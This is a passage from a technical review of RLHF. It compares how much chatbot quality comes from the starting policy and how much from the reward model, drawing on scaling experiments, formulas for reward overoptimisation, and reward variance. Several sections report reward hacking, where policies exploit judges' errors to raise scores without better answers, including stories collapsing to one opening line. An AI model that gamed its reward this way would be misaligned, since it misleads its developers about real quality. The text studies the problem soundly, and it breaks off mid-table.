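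Raghavendra and colleagues also challenged the idea that pretraining fixes what a model can know. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and taught them to the base model and to a version already fine-tuned on multi-step questions that included none of this news. They then asked questions that needed a further step, such as who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The base model answered 37% correctly and the fine-tuned version 55%. With the news item in the prompt instead, the base model answered 34% correctly and the fine-tuned version 71%. The earlier fine-tuning had made the model better at using the news.

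These results show that supervised fine-tuning does more than set a model's style. They are not evidence for the reward model, because all the training was supervised. The base model still mattered, and base models that started ahead on a task stayed ahead as the number of examples grew.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

Part of this dispute comes from the hypothesis itself, which doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or how small a "small" set of examples must be. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on the length of computer programs. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program P that uses the model and reaches the target:

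$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program's length excludes the pretrained model and the standard software libraries but includes everything else, such as any prompt, training examples or extra parameters. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones that work. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and others stored a small set of added parameters. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, examples at medium lengths and added parameters at the longest. URIAL and LIMA can therefore be compared by program length, as two ways of adapting a base model.

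Some of the programs were only a few hundred bytes long. The three base models in the study initially solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of about 545 bytes raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, about 500 bytes raised the score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

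This definition is also consistent with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A short program can produce most of a model's improvement, and the last few points may still need far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not improve much on 78.4% even with their longest programs. Whether that counts as superficial depends on the target score, and they deliberately set no threshold. The new version of the hypothesis is clearer than the old one, but without a threshold it is hard to refute.

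They also compared models at different stages of training. The best GSM8K score they could get from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pretraining. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached 58.4% after pretraining, but only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly as large as the model itself. After its developers' later training, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the score. Later training therefore raised the best achievable score by about 24 points and made a high score possible with a far shorter program. Some of this improvement may come from direct practice, since the later training included GSM8K's training problems.

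Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it. A reward model could guide such a search even if the resulting change takes few bits to write down. InstructGPT's preference rankings would all fit into about 100 kilobytes, less than the program that took Olmo 3 to 78.4%. The finding that a base model needs little extra information is therefore as compatible with training against a reward model as with SFT.

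## Experiments that change one part and hold the other fixed

Several research teams have trained sets of chatbots that differ only in their starting model or only in their reward model. When teams varied both, a better starting model usually raised the final score more than a larger reward model did, but how much more depended on the task and the models compared.

### Story writers and judges of different sizes

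In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. Each reward model compared two stories and picked the better one.

To train the judges, the researchers first built a gold evaluator by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on about 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then picked the better story in each of about 22,000 other pairs, and the researchers trained the judges to predict its choices. During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and online DPO made the winning story more likely relative to the losing one. The gold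 evaluator compared stories from different policies throughout, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

The table gives the average rating of each run's five best snapshots, for judges that gave their verdict without reasoning first.

| Policy | Judge | Rating | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 | |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1513 | +46 |
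| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1630 | +163 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1645 | +178 |

With a lead of 178 points, the higher-rated policy's story would win about 74% of the gold evaluator's comparisons, and with a lead of 46 points it would win about 57%. From this starting point, doubling the policy helped far more than doubling the judge.

The researchers also fitted a formula to all their runs. With these judges, the rating rose with the policy's size P and the judge's size J roughly as

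$$\text{rating}\approx c+176\log_2 P+136\log_2 J$$

Each doubling of the policy's size therefore added 176 points, and each doubling of the judge's size added 136. Between the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter judges, the actual increase was only about 90 points per doubling, so enlarging the judge must help more when it is very small than when it is already adequate.

The balance also depended on the kind of judge. With judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, the formula gave 119 points for each doubling of the policy's size and 116 for each doubling of the judge's. When the judge answered directly, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge beat a 4-billion policy with an 8-billion judge by 132 points. When the judge reasoned first, it lost by 86. The reasoning judges usually trained worse policies, although they predicted the gold evaluator's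 choices more accurately.

These ratings measure how well each model writes, not how much it improved. The 8-billion-parameter model probably wrote better stories than the 4-billion one from the start, so we can't conclude from the 178-point difference that it learned more from the judge.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers tried only eight of the 20 possible combinations of sizes, and every one included a 4-billion-parameter policy or a 4-billion-parameter judge. They never paired the largest policy with the largest judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger policy benefits more or less from a better judge than a weaker one does. They trained each combination only once with each kind of judge, used only one family of models, and used the same evaluator to choose each run's best snapshots and to rate them.

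The gold evaluator may also reward something other than good writing. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter direct-answer judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The researchers also had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the policy trained by a direct-answer judge in 42 pairs, whereas the gold evaluator's ratings implied it would do so in about 60. This check did not compare sizes, so it doesn't contradict the results on size, but it makes the ratings behind those results less trustworthy.

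*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes what appears to be a 2025 version of the same experiment, which found that the judge's size mattered most. The October 2026 version calls the judge's size "a major driver" but reports a slightly larger effect for the policy.

### What a larger reward model adds

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of reward-model size in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" evaluator to label 90,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The policy's score from the gold evaluator rose at first and then fell, while its score from the reward model it was trained against kept rising.

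They found that simple formulas fit these curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the improvement in the gold score. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning respectively,

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient a describes how fast true quality improves early on, and b how strongly the reward model's errors hold it back later. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell as the reward model grew. The slope of the second curve is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero at

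$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The best gold score is then 1.36, at a divergence of about 7. If a larger reward model lowers b to 0.4, the best score rises to 1.79, at a divergence of about 20. The larger reward model improves the policy mainly by letting training go further before the errors outweigh the progress.

Newer models show a similar pattern. The 2026 paper *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained several starting policies against Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally led to higher peak performance and delayed reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a judge's errors to raise its score without improving its answers. But reward hacking was severe by the end of training with every size of judge, and a KL penalty did not prevent it, so developers who use a larger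 judge still have to stop training before it sets in.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 9-billion-parameter GLM4 policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They trained both reward models on the same data, which combined preferences with labels marking solutions to mathematics and coding problems as right or wrong.

| Test | After SFT | With the 9-billion reward model | With the 32-billion reward model |
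|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

The larger reward model raised the average gain from 1.6 points to 2.8. That is a large increase in the gain from training, but a small one relative to the 50.7 the model scored before this stage. Mathematics and science benefited most, and knowledge scores fell slightly with both reward models. These runs sampled four answers to each prompt. Sampling 16 narrowed the gap between the two reward models by about half, with averages of 53.0 for the smaller and 53.6 for the larger. The smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language assistants. Hou and colleagues suggested that the larger one had learned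 some of the noise in the preference data.

Ivison and colleagues found a similar division between mathematics and other skills. They repeated their PPO training of Tülu 2 13B with a reward model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, built from the same UltraFeedback preferences. The score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, was 46 before PPO, 53 with the smaller reward model and 58 with the larger one. But the larger reward model raised the average over all their tests only from 62.2 to 62.8, and factuality and coding fell by 0.6 and 0.4 points.

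The 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better at choosing between answers than this small increase suggests. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers from Tülu 2 (best-of-n selection), the 13-billion model raised the average score on tests with longer answers by 5.8 points, and the 70-billion model raised it by 10.3. The policy gained little of this extra benefit from PPO training. Hou and colleagues also found that training improved their policy much less than best-of-n selection did. A weak result from training against a larger reward model may therefore be due to the training method rather than the reward model.

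The choice of prompts explains some of the loss. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from GSM8K's training set, both of their 70-billion-parameter reward models greatly improved the policy's score on GSM8K's test questions, and the best run reached 62. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with prompts from outside that dataset than with prompts from within it. A larger reward model can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar prompts more reliably, but only if the training prompts draw on that learning.

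Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 7-billion-parameter policy in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They built all four reward models from Qwen2.5 chat models and used the same preference data. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, when the scoring corrected for style. With the 7-billion reward model, much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about three points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems than the one trained with the smallest, while coding scores differed by at most one point.

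The improvement from using a larger judge usually shrinks as judges get bigger. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) used the same four sizes to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model's average score on V*, a test of finding details in pictures, was 69.1 before training and 80.1, 85.9, 88.0 and 90.1 after training with the four judges, from smallest to largest. *RANGER* (2026) trained a model to search networks of linked facts. With an 8-billion-parameter judge instead of the original 24-billion one, the model did worse than an existing method, but a 128-billion judge was only marginally better than the 24-billion one.

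### More comparisons instead of more parameters

Developers can also improve a reward model by training it on more preference data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that a given number of comparisons can produce. They assumed that the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, then

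$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with K comes from an inequality about probability distributions. For any positive number t, a policy that stays within the allowed divergence can gain at most

$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This limit is lowest, at σ√(2K), when t is √(2K)/σ. The part with M comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about any others. The best of N normally distributed values exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). The lower of the two limits applies, so extra comparisons do not raise it if the policy must stay close to its starting point, and a looser penalty does not raise it if data are scarce. The researchers also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order.

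They tested the predicted effect of data on a fixed 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. They trained smaller reward models on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and measured the best gain each could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that the gain grows slowly with more data is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

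√(log M) grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by only 1.4, and multiplying it by 1.4 again would take about 60 billion. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a calculated reweighting of sampled answers, so they did not test whether reinforcement learning follows the same law.

In the formula, M measures the reward model's data and σ measures how much the policy's candidate answers vary in quality. Because the two are multiplied, the value of better preference data depends on that variation.

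### Stronger starting policies

Ivison and colleagues also replaced the starting model, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the Tülu 2 examples and then training it with PPO. Their results provide the two-by-two comparison of starting models and reward models needed to address the question.

| Starting policy | After SFT | After PPO with a reward model of the policy's size | After PPO with a 70-billion reward model |
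|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 56.8 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

Switching to the newer starting model raised the final average by about three points with either size of reward model. Using the larger reward model raised it by less than one point. The comparison is slightly uneven because the smaller reward model had 13 billion parameters with one starting model and 8 billion with the other. Even so, the starting model accounts for much more of the difference in final averages, although PPO improved the older starting model more.

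*ACE-RL* (2025) makes a similar comparison in long-form writing. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy from the older Qwen2.5 family scored 59.6 on WritingBench when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 61.3 with an 8-billion one. A 4-billion Qwen reasoning model scored 78.2 and 79.7 with the same judges. Changing the policy raised the score by about 18 points, and changing the judge raised it by less than two. But the judge only doubled in size, while the second policy was both larger and trained to reason. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of having a judge. The smaller policy scored 44.6 before reinforcement learning, so training with the 4-billion judge added 15 points.

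In both of these comparisons, the starting policy raised final performance more than a larger reward model did. But larger policies improved less when trained against the same reward model. Gao and colleagues had found this earlier, and Hou and colleagues found it again with far larger models. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, a 9-billion-parameter policy gained an average of 4.4 points on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA, while a 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9.

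### Why larger policies gain less

The way tests score improvement may be part of the answer. A policy that starts at 90% can gain at most ten points, so a two-point gain may represent more progress than the same gain from 50%. We can check this with *Nemotron-Cascade*, which gives scores for 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models before and after RLHF with the same 72-billion-parameter reward model. The last two columns show each gain as a share of the points the model was missing before RLHF.

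| Test | 8-billion policy | 14-billion policy | Share gained, 8 billion | Share gained, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 to 89.9 | 76.9 to 93.1 | 64% | 70% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 to 67.3 | 63.1 to 72.3 | 24% | 25% |
| GPQA | 64.2 to 67.3 | 68.3 to 71.3 | 9% | 9% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 to 75.1 | 81.1 to 81.8 | 12% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 to 33.3 | 34.5 to 38.8 | 4% | 7% |

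The larger policy gained fewer points on every test except software repair, but as a share of the points each policy had left to gain, it gained as much or more on every test except AIME. Measuring gains as shares probably does not fully explain why Hou and colleagues' larger policy gained less. Their 9-billion-parameter policy averaged about 32 on the three tests before training, so its 4.4-point gain was 6.5% of the points it had left to gain. Their 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points, which would be an equal share only if it had started at about 71, and that is unlikely for a 2024 model on those tests.

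The remaining decline has two plausible explanations. The larger policy may already do most of what RLHF would teach it, so the ability comes from the starting model and any reward model could add little. Or the larger policy may still have much to learn, but from differences between answers that the fixed reward model cannot detect. In that case the reward model limits the gain, and a better one would increase it.

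A formula from Gao and colleagues shows how both could happen together. Suppose that a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus random error, that both are normally distributed, and that their standard deviations are σ and τ. When an answer scores above average, the share of its lead that reflects real quality is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

In best-of-n with 16 answers, the highest score will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by the share that is real gives an expected gain of

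$$1.77\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

Now suppose that a larger policy writes better answers on average but that they vary half as much in quality.

| Policy | σ | Gain with a perfect judge (τ = 0) | Gain with an imperfect judge (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Larger | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

A perfect judge improves the larger policy half as much as the smaller one, because the larger policy's answers differ less from one another. The imperfect judge improves the larger policy less than a third as much as the smaller one, because the judge's errors are large compared with these smaller differences. Replacing the imperfect judge with a perfect one would more than double the larger policy's gain but raise the smaller policy's by only about 40%. Training strong and weak policies against judges of different quality would therefore help separate the two explanations.

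The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Hou and colleagues found that gains fell as the policy grew, with both a 32-billion-parameter and a 200-billion-parameter reward model. This fits the view that the larger policies had less left to learn, but the researchers suspected inaccurate reward models, and even the 200-billion-parameter one could still be inaccurate. In Ivison and colleagues' table, the 70-billion-parameter reward model helped the stronger starting policy (0.9 points) slightly more than the weaker one (0.6 points). One would expect this if the smaller reward model were the limit, but the difference is too small to mean much.

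Gao and colleagues' results favour the starting model more clearly. Their larger and smaller policies reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. They suggested that a larger policy may model the human demonstrations better, and so start with better answers without searching harder for high rewards. But *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* points out that testing only two policy sizes cannot rule out a threshold above which policies exploit a reward model much more.

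The story-writing experiment may show such an effect. With a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion policy at about step 130, and then their ratings fell. The judge may have stopped giving useful guidance to the larger policies sooner, although Raychev, Lile and Rafailov did not establish the cause.

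Larger policies sometimes gain more from reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on tasks that required a long series of tool calls. The performance gaps between them widened during training under all four reward schemes. When only success was rewarded, the smallest model made little progress at first, while the largest improved quickly. This is consistent with the fact that a policy must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can strengthen what it did. A larger starting model may therefore gain more on a task that smaller models can barely do, and less on one it already does well. The RLHF experiments in which larger policies gained less mostly used tasks on which the policies had already received substantial supervised training.

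### The trouble with counting parameters

Most of these experiments describe both models by their number of parameters. This makes the comparison look more exact than it is, because parameter count is a poor guide to quality when models come from different families or generations. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B was a better starting policy than Llama 2 13B despite being smaller. If we compared the two policies only by size, the results would seem to show that a smaller policy makes a better chatbot.

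Size is an even poorer measure of reward models, because they differ in what information they receive and how they use it. For example:

- *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained the same Llama 3.1 policy against two reward models. The policy trained against the 7-billion one scored 6.7% higher across 20 benchmarks than the policy trained against the 72-billion one. But the smaller reward model also had a reference answer to compare with each new answer.
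- In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion policy learned more science from a 1.7-billion judge than from an 8-billion one. The smaller judge was a probe, which takes a score from a model's internal activity, while the larger one wrote its verdict as text.
- *QUBRIC* (2026) gave its judges a list of criteria for each question. A 32-billion judge then trained a policy about as well as a 235-billion judge or a leading commercial model did.
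- *ACE-RL* had its judge check specific requirements instead of grading the whole answer. With the same 4-billion judge, this raised the 1.5-billion policy's score from 59.6 to 71.3, while doubling the judge's size under the old method had added less than two points.

An experiment that enlarges a reward model without changing its method can greatly understate how much a better reward model would help. Likewise, an experiment that only enlarges the starting policy can understate how much a better starting policy would help, because size is only one way to improve it.

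Computation might seem a fairer unit. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read or write a token and 6N to learn from it. In the story-writing experiment, the policy wrote each token and learned from it, and the frozen starting policy read it once for comparison, for a total of about 10N. The judge read each story twice, which took about 4N for its own N. On this rough count, the two best runs, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge, each needed about 96 billion operations per token of story. They produced about equally good writers.

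But this count leaves out pretraining and the training of the judges. A judge that reasons before answering would also need far more computation for each verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy would cost about twice as much to run every time someone used it, so a developer who expects millions of users might prefer to spend more on the judge, even though a larger policy is the easier way to raise the rating.

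Settings that belong to neither model can matter as much as size. In the story-writing project, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's best gold rating from under 400 to 1122 with the models' sizes unchanged. When Ivison and colleagues changed only the training prompts for their Llama 3 policy, adding more mathematics and code, its average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below its score before PPO. Unless researchers tune these settings separately for each pair of models, some of the difference they attribute to the policy or the reward model may come from settings that suit one pair better.

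## Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best chatbot

According to the third position, how much RLHF achieves depends on how well the reward model suits the starting policy, so neither has a fixed share of the credit. If some reward models were instead better than others for every policy, developers could test a reward model once and know how much it would help any chatbot.

Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. Meta's researchers expected a more accurate reward model to lead directly to a better Llama 2 chatbot. In the story-writing experiment, however, the judges that reasoned first were more accurate but usually trained worse policies. Other researchers have repeatedly found the same problem, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap".

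### How well accuracy predicts the result

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and stopped training these at different points to vary their accuracy, which ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, for example. For all three sizes of T5, the best results came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

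This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues scored the finished policies with three other reward models, which were right only 70% to 78% of the time. These were barely more accurate than the best of the reward models being tested, so scoring errors could explain some of the paradox. The study also used only one dataset and one reward model design.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold evaluator and treated the others as imperfect substitutes for it. They then measured how much of the possible improvement a policy lost when they optimised it for a substitute instead of the gold evaluator.

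More accurate substitute reward models generally gave better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But substitutes with similar accuracy often gave quite different results, and the most accurate one was often not the best. In the PPO runs, it averaged 0.52 on a score that gives 1 for finishing first and 0.5 for finishing second. Accuracy on mathematics questions predicted mathematics performance well for best-of-n (0.61) but hardly at all for PPO (0.15). Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, which changes one set of parameters for all of them.

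They also worked out what accuracy would tell us if a reward model's errors were purely random. Suppose, as in the formula from Gao and colleagues, that the score is the true quality plus independent error, with standard deviations σ and τ. The chance of ranking a random pair correctly is then

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\tau}{\sigma}$$

where π is the number 3.14, not a policy. The share of a high score that reflects real quality follows directly from the accuracy:

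$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}=\cos^2\big(\pi(1-\text{accuracy})\big)$$

If a reward model's errors were random, then at 70% accuracy, about 35% of one answer's lead in score over another would reflect a real difference in quality. The share would be half at 75% accuracy and about 65% at 80%. Accuracy would then be nearly all a developer needed to know.

Wen and colleagues used substitute reward models, all roughly 70% to 80% accurate, to select answers more and more strictly. With one gold evaluator, true quality hardly ever fell, but with another, it eventually fell for nearly every substitute. These results did not fit the prediction, probably because real errors are not independent noise. If a reward model always overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy can exploit that, which it could not do if the same number of mistakes were scattered.

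### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Both of those studies used reward models in place of human judges. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the finished chatbots. One policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine well-known reward models each picked the answers they rated highest, and the researchers used DPO to train a copy of the policy on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the chatbots without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

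The scores come from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The accuracy column shows how often each reward model agreed with Chatbot Arena's visitors on hard prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
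| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *None (the starting policy)* | | *1178* |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so four of the nine reward models gave no detectable improvement. One of those four was by far the largest, with 340 billion parameters. The best reward model raised the policy's score by 38 points. As visitors judged them, this closed about three-quarters of the gap between the policy and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a chatbot almost nine times the policy's size that scored 1228 without extra training.

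Accuracy predicted the final scores in the table fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7, and LMArena found that no other measure on its human preference data did better. Each reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompt was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers think a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, so strength elsewhere does not make up for it.

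The differences in accuracy were small, though. A rule that always prefers the longer answer would have scored 59.8%, better than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, still trained one of the better chatbots.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified something that accuracy leaves out. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model places answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are, and in particular on how far apart it places the answers that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance:

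$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt x. Equivalently, the variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. Because the definition includes the policy, a reward model has a separate reward variance for each policy.

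A simplified policy shows why this affects learning. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, θ_y, for each possible answer y, and that an answer's probability is proportional to exp(θ_y). Leaving out the KL penalty, the slope of the expected reward with respect to θ_y is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

Training moves each θ_y in proportion to its slope. An answer's slope is large only if the answer is reasonably common and its score is well above or below average. Because probabilities are never greater than 1, the squared slopes add up to no more than the reward variance:

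$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)^2\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2$$

If the variance is close to zero, every slope is also close to zero. The objective is then nearly flat around the starting policy, so training has almost no gradient to follow, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for language models in general, with the KL penalty included. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

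$$\big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The limit on training speed applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's own score. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes the minimum time ten times as long. A small slope cannot steepen quickly once training begins, because the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

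### A worked example

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. A is poor, B is good and C is excellent, but the policy hardly ever writes C.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score from judge 1 | Score from judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poor) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B (good) | 0.3999 | 0.51 | 1 |
| C (excellent) | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

Judge 1 ranks all three answers correctly. But it gives almost the same score to A and B, which make up nearly everything the policy writes, so the reward variance is only about 0.00005. Judge 2 gets one of the three pairs wrong, placing B above C, but its reward variance is about 0.24, nearly 5,000 times as high.

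If each θ_y moves once, by exactly its slope, the probability of B rises from 40% to 52% with judge 2, but only to 40.1% with judge 1. A developer who stopped after a few steps would get a much better chatbot from judge 2, even though it is less accurate.

A developer who could train indefinitely would prefer judge 1. With β at 0.05, the reweighting formula implies that the best policy under judge 1 gives C about 67% of the time, while the best policy under judge 2 gives B almost always and C almost never. The formula describes where training would end, but reward variance affects how quickly training progresses. Developers often stop RLHF after a few passes through the prompts, so speed can matter more than the endpoint.

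Multiplying all of judge 1's scores by 70 would raise their variance to judge 2's level. But real training estimates the slopes from a few sampled answers, and larger scores magnify the errors in those estimates along with the slopes. When Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary runs, the pattern of results didn't change.

They also proved that examples like this exist at almost any level of accuracy. For a simplified policy like the one above, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong can be fast if it scores a single good answer far above the rest. Even then, the proof's upper limit on training time grows as that answer becomes rarer in the starting policy.

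The problem does not arise with best-of-n, because it uses only the order in which the reward model ranks the answers, not the size of its scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method. DPO on a reward model's choices, as in the Chatbot Arena test, doesn't use the size of the scores either. This may be why accuracy predicted the results of that test quite well, and why Wen and colleagues found that it predicted results better for best-of-n than for PPO.

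### Testing the theory

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the Arena test, as the gold evaluator. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, to use with a policy built on Pythia 2.8B. The five differed in the share of training pairs that came from the policy rather than from other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores for half of the prompts divided by 1,000, which kept every ranking correct but lowered the variance of the scores. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO, which takes less compute than PPO.

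The sixth reward model was 100% accurate, but it improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than the others, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, but this advantage disappeared with longer training. True quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors.

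Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in three other set-ups, with less clear results. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the gain in true quality after one pass. The last column averages reward variance with accuracy, measured on both the policy's answers and other models' answers.

| Set-up | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy together |
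|---|---|---|---|
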